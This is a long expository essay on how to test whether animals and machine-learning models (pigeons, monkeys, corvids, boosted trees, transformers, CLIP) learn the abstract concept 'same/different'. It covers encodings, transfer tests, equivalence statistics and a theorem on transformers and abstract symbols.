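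Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer drives performance and the form of the input hardly matters, but their accuracy figures don't fully fit this conclusion. Among the best saved copies of the models that answered with a single token, those that read whole numbers were right 85% of the time and those that read digits were right 99%.

The evidence from inside the models is clearer. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the digits of the answer from the activations at the equals sign, before the model had written anything. The models wrote numbers with the units first. In models that answered digit by digit, the probes could recover only the units, regardless of how the model had read the question. In models that answered with one token, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. The form of the answer changed how the models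 did the sum, much as the pecking requirement changed how Wright's pigeons matched.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a related effect with six-digit addition. A model that received numbers in groups of three digits formed representations that revealed a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, but a model that received most numbers whole did not.

Newer models are less affected by changes in how numbers are formatted. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), most models handled numbers with commas and other formatting much as they handled plain ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly. But papers still rarely report how their models split numbers. Of the 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, only about 10% did, and 69% compared models that split numbers differently without reporting it.

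### Task demands

The way a researcher asks a question can hide what a trained model knows. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for challenges that a test imposes but does not aim to measure, such as remembering the instructions. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

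In one of their grammar tests, the researchers could show a model the sentences "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and ask which is more grammatical. The answer would then depend on the model's ability to interpret the question as well as its knowledge of grammar. Or they could check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability, which involves no question. In other tests, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between fixed options.

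Models generally did better under the less demanding method, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. Statistical tests supported this trend in three of the four domains, and one model family, Pythia, showed little change in some of them. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of training, and it showed its abilities earlier under the less demanding methods.

Hu and Frank argue that reducing a test's unrelated demands does not make it lenient. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the sums harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds demands that have nothing to do with arithmetic. But fixed answer options can also cause problems. They cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing among options that included deliberately misleading ones.

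The models in this study are now old. If the trend continued, the scores of the larger models that followed should drop less when a question is awkward. But the score of a small transformer built for a single experiment may still drop a lot. In a same/different test, it is safer to compare the probabilities the transformer assigns to the two answers than to ask it for an explanation.

### Fair comparisons between people and machines

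Firestone collects cases in which changing the conditions reversed a conclusion, including some that concern the limits of human eyesight. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network call it a dog, though people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes to fool networks even when the images were first passed through a model of the human retina. People who glimpsed these altered cats tended to see dogs too.

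A machine may also be limited in the answers it can give. Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people choosing from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

Sometimes a fair comparison needs different materials for each learner. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture, but they suddenly fail when the patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks seemed to get worse gradually as the patch shrank, but the experimenters had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

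Firestone judged that people and networks really do differ on the same/different task. Kim and colleagues had trained nine convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, and all performed at or near chance. In one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network could not get significantly above chance after a million. Poor human eyesight could not explain the difference, since people did better, and both people and networks chose between the same two answers.

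Later work supports that verdict only for networks trained from scratch. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) also got chance results when they trained networks from random starting weights on pairs of squiggles. They then took networks pretrained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with captions, and trained them further on squiggles. A transformer trained this way typically scored 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs, although one run in five did much worse. A convolutional network with the same kind of pretraining reached 97.7% on new squiggles, so a convolutional design does not prevent a network from learning the task.

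The choice of training pictures also mattered. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained the same transformer on photographs, it got every new photograph right but scored 50% on squiggles. It had probably learned to compare colours and textures, which squiggles lack.

The answer key also needs checking. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks. On average, the participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. A same/different test has a clearer key, but someone still has to decide whether two Ks in different fonts count as the same.

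### Choosing encodings and training

Anyone who compares trees, a transformer and a rule learner should settle the following matters before looking at results on new symbols. Begin by listing what each encoding makes easy and what it makes hard or impossible. For pairs of letters, the list might look like this:

| Encoding of K R | Easy | Hard or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers 11 and 18 | Using alphabetical order and distance | Using the letters' shapes |
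| Two tokens | Recognizing each symbol seen in training | Judging a symbol absent from all training, whose vector still has its random starting values |
| Two constants in a logical fact | Stating a rule that covers any symbol | Using a relation that the programmer left out |
| An image | Comparing shapes | Treating a K in two fonts as one letter |

The list should describe what the learner can distinguish, which may differ from what the experimenter sees. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes pigeons that trained on red and green and then did well on yellow and blue. Pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green, so the test colours were not really new to them, and their success was weak evidence that they had grasped matching.

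The next step is to test each learner under several encodings and report all the results, because the choice of encoding can decide the outcome. For example, a column that holds the difference between the two letters' positions would give the trees most of the answer. Researchers should choose settings by accuracy on cases of the kind seen in training, as Tartaglini and colleagues did before they trained five copies of each network and tested them on other kinds of picture.

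A fair test gives each learner the same information, even if the format differs. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) describes same/different experiments in which pigeons saw smaller pictures than monkeys did, so that the pictures filled the same part of each animal's view. For the letters, the experimenter can either give alphabetical order to all three learners or withhold it from the trees by numbering the letters at random and repeating the test with several numberings.

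Training should also be comparable across learners. In those experiments, pigeons had to peck the first picture 20 times, rhesus monkeys had to touch it 10 times, and capuchins did not have to touch it at all. The number of touches affected how readily rhesus monkeys learned to handle new pictures, so it may account for some of the difference between species. Models should get the same training pairs, comparable effort in tuning their settings, and a stopping rule fixed in advance. One pass through the data is not equivalent for trees and a transformer, so stopping at the same accuracy is usually better than stopping after the same number of passes.

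The last decision is how to compare a model pretrained on vast data with one trained from scratch. If the claim is about finished systems, pretraining counts as part of the learner. If the claim is about what a model learns from the training pairs, the comparison also needs a copy of the same model that starts from random weights, which Tartaglini and colleagues included. They also found that a simple classifier could use CLIP's features to judge new pairs with 80% to 100% accuracy before the network itself had any same/different training. The high scores are therefore little evidence of how easily a transformer can learn "same" from squiggles alone. Similarly, leaving K out of the training pairs doesn't make it new to a pretrained language model, so invented symbols are safer.

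### Can enough adjustment make any learner pass?

A critic may object that, with enough adjustments, any learner will pass. If researchers add a column that records whether the two letters match, even the simplest program will get every pair right. Katz and colleagues leave themselves open to this objection. They want to suspend judgment on an animal's failure until researchers know which conditions its performance depends on, and they expect full concept learning to appear "if the right parameter is manipulated". If researchers keep changing the procedure until an animal passes, and discount every failure on the way, no result can refute that expectation.

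But a learner may still fail after the test is adjusted. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human signers and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence of a real difference than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because it can't be explained by an inability to make the sounds.

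Researchers can also check whether an adjustment gives away the answer by trying it on a program that only memorizes its training cases. Such a program should fail on new letters, so if it passes with the extra column, the column gave away the answer.

Researchers also have to report the adjustments as part of the claim. "Pigeons can learn the matching concept" leaves out most of what Wright did. It is more accurate to say that pigeons learned it from three cartoons on the chamber floor when they had to peck the sample 20 times. When the claim is stated that way, other researchers know what to repeat and what to vary, and the 2008 follow-up is a reason to narrow it rather than abandon it.

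The amount of adjustment each learner needs is also a result. Katz and colleagues argue that species may differ more in how quickly they learn abstract concepts than in whether they can learn them. If trees need a specially prepared column to pass and a transformer does not, the two may still agree on every pair tested, but any claim that they share the concept has to include the fact that the trees needed the column.

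## Testing transfer to new cases

A transfer test uses new cases to which the concept applies but which a learner cannot solve by remembering the training cases. The researcher compares accuracy on these cases with baseline accuracy, measured in the same session on cases of the kind seen in training.

Psychologists tightened the rules for transfer tests over about thirty years. In a 2007 review, Katz and colleagues set out three requirements. The test items must be new and unlike the training items, no test item may appear twice, and accuracy on the new items must equal the baseline.

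### Why the test needs these rules

An animal may answer a familiar item correctly because it remembers what earned food before. It may also respond the same way to a new item that merely resembles a familiar one, which psychologists call stimulus generalization. This helped the pigeons that went from red and green to yellow and blue. In a follow-up, pigeons trained on a circle and a cross did well on red and green, which were clearly new to them. But *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway, so their quick success is poor evidence that they carried a matching concept over from the shapes. The researcher also needs to know how a learner without the earlier training does on the test items.

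Both items in a test pair have to be new. If one is a familiar K and the other is a symbol the learner has never seen, the learner can answer "different" just because only one is familiar.

Repeating test items is risky because animals usually earn food for correct answers during the test and may quickly learn the answers. When there are too few new items to avoid repetition, Katz and colleagues ask for the results from the first trial with each item, or a statistical check that accuracy stayed level across repetitions. A transformer with fixed weights cannot learn from a test in this way, but a language model can pick up a pattern from earlier examples in the same prompt. Researchers can also fit a model to the test items by rerunning the test after every adjustment and keeping the version that scores best.

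Full transfer, the requirement that an animal do as well on new items as at baseline, is the most contested of the three because many animals do better than chance on new items without reaching it. Katz and colleagues imagine a baseline of 90% and a transfer score of 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The animal might use the concept for half of its answers and guess the rest, which would average 70%. Or it might lack the concept and respond to each new item as it would to the most similar old one, which is right more often than not. It might also have the concept but be put off by anything unfamiliar. If 70% is a group average, half the animals might have the concept and half might be guessing.

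Wright, Shyan and Jitsumori (1990) got a clearer result with two rhesus monkeys in *Auditory same/different concept learning by monkeys*. The monkeys trained on 38 natural and environmental sounds and judged 77.3% of those trials correctly. With 138 new sounds, they scored 78.8% on first hearing. If the monkeys had relied on memory of particular sounds, they should have scored lower on the new ones. The similar scores are evidence of transfer only because the monkeys scored well above 50% on the training sounds, since a learner that guesses on every trial also does equally well on old and new sounds.

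### Doubling the training set

In experiments published between 2002 and 2006, Katz, Wright and their co-workers applied these rules to rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons. Each animal saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. It earned a reward for touching or pecking the lower picture if the pictures were the same, or the rectangle if they were different.

Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, of which 8 match and 56 do not. Each session had 100 trials, half with matching pairs. Once an animal reached a set standard, it had six test sessions, each with 90 baseline trials and 10 transfer trials that used pictures it had never seen. The experimenters then repeatedly doubled the training set, to 16, 32, 64 and 128 pictures, and for pigeons continued to 256, 512 and 1,024. They retrained the animals after each doubling and repeated the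 transfer test at every size except 16.

*Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) reports that all three species took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first eight pictures and then scored 50% on new ones. Their transfer scores rose as the training set grew. Monkeys reached full transfer at 128 pictures and pigeons at 256, with scores of 80% to 85%. *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)* (Goodman, 2011) reports that pigeons showed no transfer at 8 or 32 pictures, partial transfer at 64 and 128, and full transfer from 256 onwards.

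More pictures also meant more training and more tests, and either might have caused the improvement. To check this, the experimenters kept one group of pigeons and one rhesus monkey on the original eight pictures and gave them the transfer tests at the same points in training. Another group of pigeons stayed on eight pictures and took only one test, at the end. Neither group of pigeons showed transfer, although the birds that took every test saw 420 new pairs. The monkey improved on its second and third tests but fell back to chance on the fourth, so the evidence that set size caused the improvement is stronger for pigeons than for monkeys.

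A critic can still object that a larger training set contains more pictures that happen to resemble the test pictures. The experimenters had chosen dissimilar test pictures, and people's ratings of the similarity between test and training pictures had little or no correlation with the animals' accuracy. This answers the objection only to the extent that animals and people see similarity alike, and pigeons' treatment of colours shows that they sometimes do not. *Generalization hypothesis of abstract-concept learning* (2007) examined the objection in a meta-analysis of all three species. Katz, Sturz and Wright (2010) summarize the result in *Domain is a Moving Target for Relational Learning*, reporting that transfer rose with set size much faster than any account based on generalization would predict. Resemblance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it may have helped with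 some pictures.

### Birds that store food, and pigeons with a better start

Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of pine seeds and find them again months later. Wright, Kelly and their co-workers suspected that this habit might make the birds good at learning relations, and gave them the same task. After training with eight pictures, the nutcrackers scored 66% on new ones. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that their average transfer score then rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the set size doubled. The score reached the baseline at 128 pictures.

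The experimenters then tested ten black-billed magpies, which rely less on stored food. In *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017), the magpies did as well as the nutcrackers, which is evidence against food storing as the explanation for the nutcrackers' performance.

The pigeons' slower progress depended partly on how many pictures they had started with. Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009), in *Abstract-Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, started new groups on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The group that started on 32 learned the task as quickly as earlier birds had learned it with 8, and transferred better than those birds did once their set had grown to 32. The groups that started on 64 and 1,024 took somewhat longer to learn the task but showed full transfer on their first test. Starting on a small set had apparently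 hampered the original pigeons long after the set had grown.

| Animals | Score on new pictures after training on 8 | Set size at which testing showed full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% | 128 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | Above chance | 128 |
| Pigeons that started on 8 | 50% | 256 |
| Pigeons that started on 64 | Not applicable | 64 |

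Nakamura and colleagues conclude that, without this carryover, pigeons transfer as well as monkeys at 32 and 64 pictures. But the monkeys in that comparison had started on eight pictures, so the species may still differ in how much starting with few pictures limits later transfer. Testing this would require monkeys that start on 32 or 64 pictures.

Some animals need far less training. Wright and Kelly describe an experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik in which newly hatched ducklings spent 25 minutes with one moving pair of objects, either identical or different. Half an hour later, they preferred to follow a new pair with the same relation. Because both pairs in the test were new, there was no baseline for classing the result as full or partial transfer.

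### Why a curve is more useful than one test

A graph of transfer accuracy against the number of training items is called a set-size function. A researcher who tested transfer only after training with eight pictures might have concluded that nutcrackers have the concept "same" and that monkeys and pigeons do not. With 128 pictures, monkeys would also have passed, and with 256, so would pigeons. Each conclusion is accurate for its set size but misleading as a general statement about the species.

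The shape of the transfer curve also helps to separate explanations. A program that only stores pairs should stay at chance on new items, however large its training set. One with the identity relation built in should do well even after training on the smallest set. A learner that switches from memorizing pairs to using the relation should improve suddenly. Katz, Sturz and Wright saw a steady rise in their animals and took it as evidence against such a switch. But an average can hide jumps that come at different times in different animals, so the individual curves matter as well.

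*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar comparison between machines. Its system codes each object in an image as bits and feeds corresponding bits from two objects into small lookup tables. A new object may have an unfamiliar code, but each of its bits is still either the same as or different from the corresponding bit of another object. The system's accuracy fell only slightly even when it trained on very few objects, while the transformers needed varied training data. This result for transformers fits a theorem that certain transformers will handle unseen symbols if they train on enough data.

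The flat curve is due as much to the wiring as to the learning, because the designers built in the comparison of like with like. This design makes it hard for the system to express and combine several relations at once. A study that tests the system against trees and a rule learner should likewise report which of them had a comparison built in.

Researchers can also run a cleaner version of the animal experiment on models. They can train a fresh copy at each set size, which removes carryover from earlier sets, and hold the number of training trials constant. Doing the same with animals would require a new group for each set size.

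### When a learner fails with new items

Katz, Sturz and Wright came to doubt what most researchers had assumed for decades, that an animal that failed a transfer test had memorized its training items. In one of the experiments they cite, pigeons and rhesus monkeys trained on half the pairs that eight pictures can make. The animals then transferred what they had learned to the other half and to upside-down versions of the pictures, but not to new pictures. They had apparently learned a relation and applied it only to pictures like the ones they knew. Katz, Sturz and Wright call this restricted-domain relational learning.

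A researcher who tests models on letters should therefore hold out some letters entirely, and also some pairs of familiar letters, including matching pairs. If K has appeared in training only in non-matching pairs, a model with separate rules for each letter has learned nothing that would lead it to call K K "same". A model that labels the held-out pairs correctly but fails on new letters has done more than memorize pairs.

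Later training can also narrow the range of new cases to which learning transfers. Katz, Sturz and Wright took six pigeons that had reached full transfer with 1,024 pictures and retrained them on the original eight. After at least seven sessions, the birds averaged 93.6% on the eight pictures, up from about 84%, and 75.8% on new ones, down from about 85%. The earlier scores are calculated from the reported changes.

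About half of the new 18-point gap therefore came from better performance on the eight pictures, so reporting only the gap would exaggerate what the birds had lost. The experimenters could not say why transfer fell. The contrast between very familiar and completely new pictures may have disturbed the birds, or the eight pictures may have brought back their old way of solving the task. Three further rounds of training and testing changed little. Anyone who trains a model further on a narrow set should repeat the transfer test afterwards.

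### How to show that two scores are equal

Full transfer means that an animal is as accurate on new items as on trained ones. Researchers often infer it when the two scores do not differ significantly, as Goodman describes. But the test they use is designed to detect differences, and in a small experiment it can miss a large one.

Suppose a learner gets 54 of 60 training items right and 48 of 60 new ones, or 90% and 80%. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance:

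z = (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 60 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 60) ≈ 1.55

A 90% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no loss and with a loss of half the distance from 90% to chance. The usual reasoning would still credit the learner with full transfer, because z is below 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as five points. The researcher may then claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies within five points of zero, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. With both accuracies at 90% and an observed difference of exactly zero, the number of trials needed in each condition is:

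n = 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 × (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 195

The 1.645 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate in a 90% interval. Chance will rarely make the two observed scores identical, however, even if the learner is equally good at both kinds of item. A study with 195 trials in each condition would therefore nearly always fail to show equivalence. For an 80% probability of success when the true accuracies are equal, the calculation needs an allowance for chance variation:

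n = 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 × ((1.645 + 1.282) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 617

Such numbers are hard to reach in animal experiments. The pigeons' six-session tests had 540 baseline trials but only 60 transfer trials per bird. At 90% accuracy, the interval for one bird would extend about 6.7 points either way, so even identical scores could not have shown equivalence within five points. With the same ratio of nine baseline trials to each transfer trial, it would take 343 transfer trials to reach the 80% probability. At ten transfer trials a session, a single bird would need 35 sessions and more than 500 new pictures.

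Several birds together can provide stronger evidence than one. The six pigeons' scores, about 85% on new pictures and 84% on familiar ones, probably support a claim of equivalence within five points, but only just, and only if the birds differed from one another by no more than chance. Full transfer is plausible for the larger sets, where the two averages are nearly equal, but the set size at which an animal first reaches it is uncertain. A smaller sample would make a significant difference harder to detect, so animals would seem to reach full transfer at a smaller set size.

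### Counting trained runs as individuals

Those calculations treat every trial as independent evidence, but a thousand trials with one pigeon show only how that pigeon behaves, not how much pigeons vary. For trained models, the equivalent of an individual animal is a run, which is one complete training from a given random start with its own order of examples. A researcher can test a finished model on a million pairs in minutes and get a very narrow interval for its accuracy, but a model from another run may still behave differently.

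Suppose five runs differ from their own baselines on new symbols by −1, 0, −2, +1 and −38 points. The median loss is one point, which looks like full transfer. The mean loss is eight points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 24 to a gain of 8. It is sensible to report that four runs transferred and one did not, and to print all five scores. Tartaglini and colleagues similarly reported the poor run of their best network alongside the medians.

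Five successes in five runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a training procedure that fails up to 45% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more takes 59 successes in a row, which requires little compute for boosted trees and small transformers. A rule learner that always searches in the same order will return the same rule from the same examples, so each of its runs should use different examples.

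Copies of a pretrained model all share the same pretraining. If five copies are each trained further from a different random start, they count as five individuals for a claim about the further training, but as only one for a claim about the effects of that kind of pretraining.

### Same and different in images

Tartaglini and colleagues (2023) show how much a conclusion about transfer depends on the difference between training and test items. For each of four kinds of object, they used 1,200 objects for training, 300 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. The table gives the median accuracy, in per cent, of the transformer pretrained with CLIP.

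| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

All four versions scored at least 99.4% on new objects of the kind used in training, so this test alone would have led to the same conclusion about each. Only the version trained on squiggles did well on all the other kinds of object tested.

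The 100 test objects of each kind appeared in 6,400 images. Half of these showed matching pairs, so each object appeared with a copy of itself in an average of 32 placements. The network's weights were fixed, so it could not learn from the repetition, but the 6,400 images are not independent cases.

A further test explains some of the failures. In the coloured-shape training set, matching objects shared colour, texture and shape, and the others differed in all three. When the experimenters showed the trained network two objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes, it classified them as "same" 89% of the time. A copy trained on plain grey shapes did so only 2% of the time. Both networks scored perfectly on new objects of the kind they were trained on. Nothing in the coloured training set showed whether shape mattered, and the network trained on it relied mostly on colour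 and texture.

The hardest test used 1,024 realistic images of 16 computer-modelled objects on a table. The objects stood at different angles, so two objects of the same kind no longer matched pixel for pixel. Without further training, the CLIP transformers scored between 80% and 90%, depending on their training data. Tartaglini and colleagues regard their results as evidence of an abstract concept of equality. By the standard of Katz and colleagues, though, 80% to 90% is partial transfer when the baseline is nearly 100%. The same range of explanations is possible for this result as for the imaginary animal's 70%.

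Later research has moved to general-purpose models, whose answers also depend on how the objects look. *Investigating Same-Different Concept Understanding in Generative Multimodal Models* found that text-to-image models' grasp of "same" and "different" varied across texture, colour, rotation and size.

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested whether models that accept both images and text could tell if an object in one image was identical to an object in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did no better than weaker models when the objects appeared as coherent, connected wholes. They improved drastically in two other versions of the task. In one, identical objects matched pixel for pixel, so any change meant "different". The researchers suspect that the models could turn this version into a comparison of verbal descriptions. Newer models have replaced all three and may well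 score higher, but the gap between versions is still a reason to present the objects in more than one way when testing any model.

### What is new to a pretrained model

The experimenters knew which pictures their pigeons had seen in the chamber, and a researcher who trains a transformer from random weights has a complete list of its training data. For a pretrained model, such a list is usually unavailable or far too long to check by eye. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million images.

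Pretraining can spoil a transfer test by exposing the model to the test items or to the relation being tested. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that captions with phrases such as "same", "different" or "two of" helped CLIP to separate matching from non-matching pairs. If so, the relation was not new to CLIP when the researchers first showed it squiggles.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by doing all the training themselves. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) does this with synthetic images and tests three degrees of novelty: a single object in a new position, a familiar pair in a new arrangement, and a pair that never occurred in training. Both objects in a new pair may still have appeared in training as parts of other pairs, so a test of the concept "same" also needs objects that never appeared in training.

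*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) tested function vectors on new objects. A function vector is a set of internal activations that carries a relation and that researchers can insert into a model to make it apply that relation. The experimenters tuned vectors for several relations, and the vectors still worked well with ten objects that had not appeared in the tuning. This is good evidence that the vectors do not depend on particular objects, but the underlying model's pretraining data may still have included many similar objects.

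Building the items from scratch is a stronger safeguard. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) describes 19,176 images of 90 invented visual concepts, each with up to 20 increasingly altered versions. The experimenters taught five models names for the objects through examples in the prompt and compared their answers with 2,400 human judgments. Models and people reacted to the alterations in related ways, but the models kept using a name for altered objects when people no longer did. The models also had trouble with concepts that contradicted what they had learned before.

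The altered versions suggest adding non-matching pairs that differ in only one small detail to a same/different test. If the non-matching pairs all contain completely unlike shapes, a model that accepts anything roughly similar as "same" will score as well as one that checks for identity. The researcher should also test the pretrained model on the invented items before any same/different training, since any ability it shows then did not come from the training pairs.

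## A worked example with boosted trees, transformers and rule learners

On the two-symbol task, a researcher can often predict the result of a transfer test from the encoding and the way the learner trains. The predictions for boosted trees are derived from the algorithm, not from experiments, and anyone can check them by hand. The results for neural networks come mostly from published proofs and experiments. The predictions for rule learners are also derived, but a 1991 comparison provides real output to compare them with.

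Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on matching pairs and the accuracy on non-matching pairs, so a learner that gives every pair the same answer scores 50%, however rare matching pairs are.

### Trees with one column per symbol

Suppose the table has two columns for each capital letter, one for each place in the pair. The pair K R has a 1 under "first letter is K", a 1 under "second letter is R" and a 0 in the other 50 columns. If no training pair contains Q or Z, their four columns contain only 0s, so a split on any of them sends every training pair the same way. Such a split cannot reduce the error, so the algorithm never chooses it.

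The test pairs are Q Q, Q Z, Z Q and Z Z. They differ only in the four columns that no split uses, and they have a 0 in every other column. All four therefore follow the same path through each tree and get the same total score, so the model labels them all "same" or all "different". Either label is right for both pairs of one type, matching or non-matching, and wrong for both pairs of the other, so balanced accuracy is exactly 50%.

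The argument holds for any number of trees of any depth, and more training data does not help. Trees trained on 24 letters do no better on the remaining two than trees trained on eight. Their set-size function is flat at 50%, whereas the functions for monkeys and pigeons rose.

If each tree makes only one split, the model cannot even get all the familiar pairs right. A tree of depth one tests a single column, so its output depends on the first symbol alone or on the second alone. The total score for a pair (a,b) is then g(a) + h(b), where g adds up the trees that test the first symbol and h those that test the second. It follows that:

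score(a,a) + score(b,b) = g(a) + h(a) + g(b) + h(b) = score(a,b) + score(b,a)

Suppose the model outputs "same" when the score is above some threshold t. It can classify all four pairs correctly only if the left-hand side is above 2t and the right-hand side is at most 2t, which is impossible because the two sides are equal.

Trees of depth two can represent the relation on familiar letters. One tree can test whether the first letter is K and then whether the second is K, and similar trees can do the same for each of the other letters. Finding these trees is harder, because if every letter is equally common in matching and non-matching pairs, knowing the first letter gives no information about whether the pair matches. No first split reduces the error, so an algorithm that requires an improvement at every step stops before it reaches the useful second split. In practice, chance imbalances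 in a random sample usually mean that some first split does reduce the error, so the algorithm can continue.

The proof about depth one assumes that the two places have separate columns. If one column instead held the number of Ks in the pair, a single split at 1.5 would pick out K K, and trees of depth one could get all the training pairs right. The trees would still give the same answer to every pair of unseen letters.

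### Trees with number codes

Suppose the trees now have just two columns, one for each symbol in a pair, with eight training symbols coded as 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16. Suppose also that the trees get all 64 training pairs right, every threshold lies midway between neighbouring codes, and a value exactly on a threshold goes to the upper side. The possible thresholds, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 15, divide each column's range into eight intervals, and so divide the possible pairs into 64 cells with one training pair in each. The score cannot change within a cell, so a new pair gets the same answer as the training pair in its cell.

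| New pair | Training pair in the same cell | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 6, 6 | same | yes |
| 5, 7 | 6, 8 | different | yes |
| 5.2, 5.4 | 6, 6 | same | no |
| 20, 24 | 16, 16 | same | no |

If an experimenter coded eight new symbols as the odd numbers from 1 to 15, the trees would get all 64 new pairs right, because each odd number falls in the interval of a different training code. With codes from 17 upwards, the same trees would answer "same" every time and score 50%. The agreement on the first set of codes is real, but it depends on where the thresholds happen to lie.

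Adding a third column that holds the size of the difference between the two codes changes the result. In training, this column contains 0 for matching pairs and even numbers from 2 to 14 for the others, so one split at 1 separates them. That split also works for 20 and 24, and for every other pair of whole-number codes. It still gets 5.2 and 5.4 wrong, because the training data doesn't show where between 0 and 2 the boundary should lie.

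The trees have learned that a small number in the third column goes with "same", but the person who built the column supplied the comparison between the symbols. Jayawardhana, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* that boosted trees do not read column headings and have to learn how columns are related from the entries alone. A language model that receives the same table with its headings could use a heading such as "distance between letters" as a further hint.

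### Template tasks and a theorem about transformers

For transformers, the central result comes from Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* They study template tasks, in which the right answer depends on a pattern and not on the symbols that fill it. A template is a string that may contain wildcards, written as Greek letters. The same/different task has two templates:

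- αα, with the label +1
- αβ, with the label −1

Each example is a template with its wildcards replaced by symbols. Different wildcards must get different symbols, so αβ can produce K R but not K K. Templates can also contain fixed text. In one of the paper's tasks, the template is a short program that assigns values to two variables and prints one of them. The variable names are wildcards, and the model has to output the value that the program prints.

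The theorem concerns a simplified transformer that trains on n examples and then receives a string that fits one of the templates, possibly with symbols that never occurred in training. With high probability, the error in its output is at most:

C√(log(1/δ) ÷ n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here δ is a small allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant that depends on the task and the model's settings but not on n or ρ. The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on ρ, a measure of how varied the symbols are. ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability, across all symbols and templates, that a given symbol appears in an example of a given template.

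An example of αβ uses two of m equally likely symbols, so a given symbol appears with probability 2/m and the diversity ρ is m/2. Increasing m from 8 to 128 raises ρ from 4 to 64, so the √(1/ρ) term of the bound falls fourfold, from 0.5 to 0.125.

The theorem does not give a value for C. If C were 3, the diversity term would be 1.5 for 8 symbols and 0.375 for 128. The labels are +1 and −1, so an error below 1 leaves the output on the correct side of zero. With enough examples, the theorem would then guarantee correct answers after training on 128 symbols but not after training on 8. The model might still do well with 8, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

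### Why attention helps and plain networks fail

In the simplified transformer, only the last layer is trained, and every other weight keeps its random starting value. The output for a new pair then depends on how similar its representation in the random layers is to that of each training pair. Attention compares the symbols within a pair, so this similarity can depend on whether the symbols in each pair match, even if the two pairs share no symbols.

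Suppose, using invented numbers, that the similarity is 3 between two matching pairs, 2 between two non-matching pairs, and 1 between a matching pair and a non-matching one. The new pair Q Q then has a similarity of 3 to the old matching pairs and 1 to the old non-matching pairs, while Q Z has similarities of 1 and 2. Because these profiles differ, the last layer can give the two pairs different answers. Q Q also has nearly the same profile as an old matching pair such as K K, so its output is close to +1, the average label of the old matching pairs.

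High diversity matters because the argument requires most pairs of training examples to have no symbols in common. With only a few symbols, the examples in many pairs resemble each other only because they share a symbol, such as K. The proof mainly shows that, for almost any choice of the model's settings, the similarities differ enough to separate the templates.

A plain fully connected network has no attention. If it receives one input column for each combination of symbol and place, and only its last layer is trained, the similarity between two pairs depends only on how many places contain the same symbol in both. Q Q and Q Z match no training pair in either place, so their profiles are identical.

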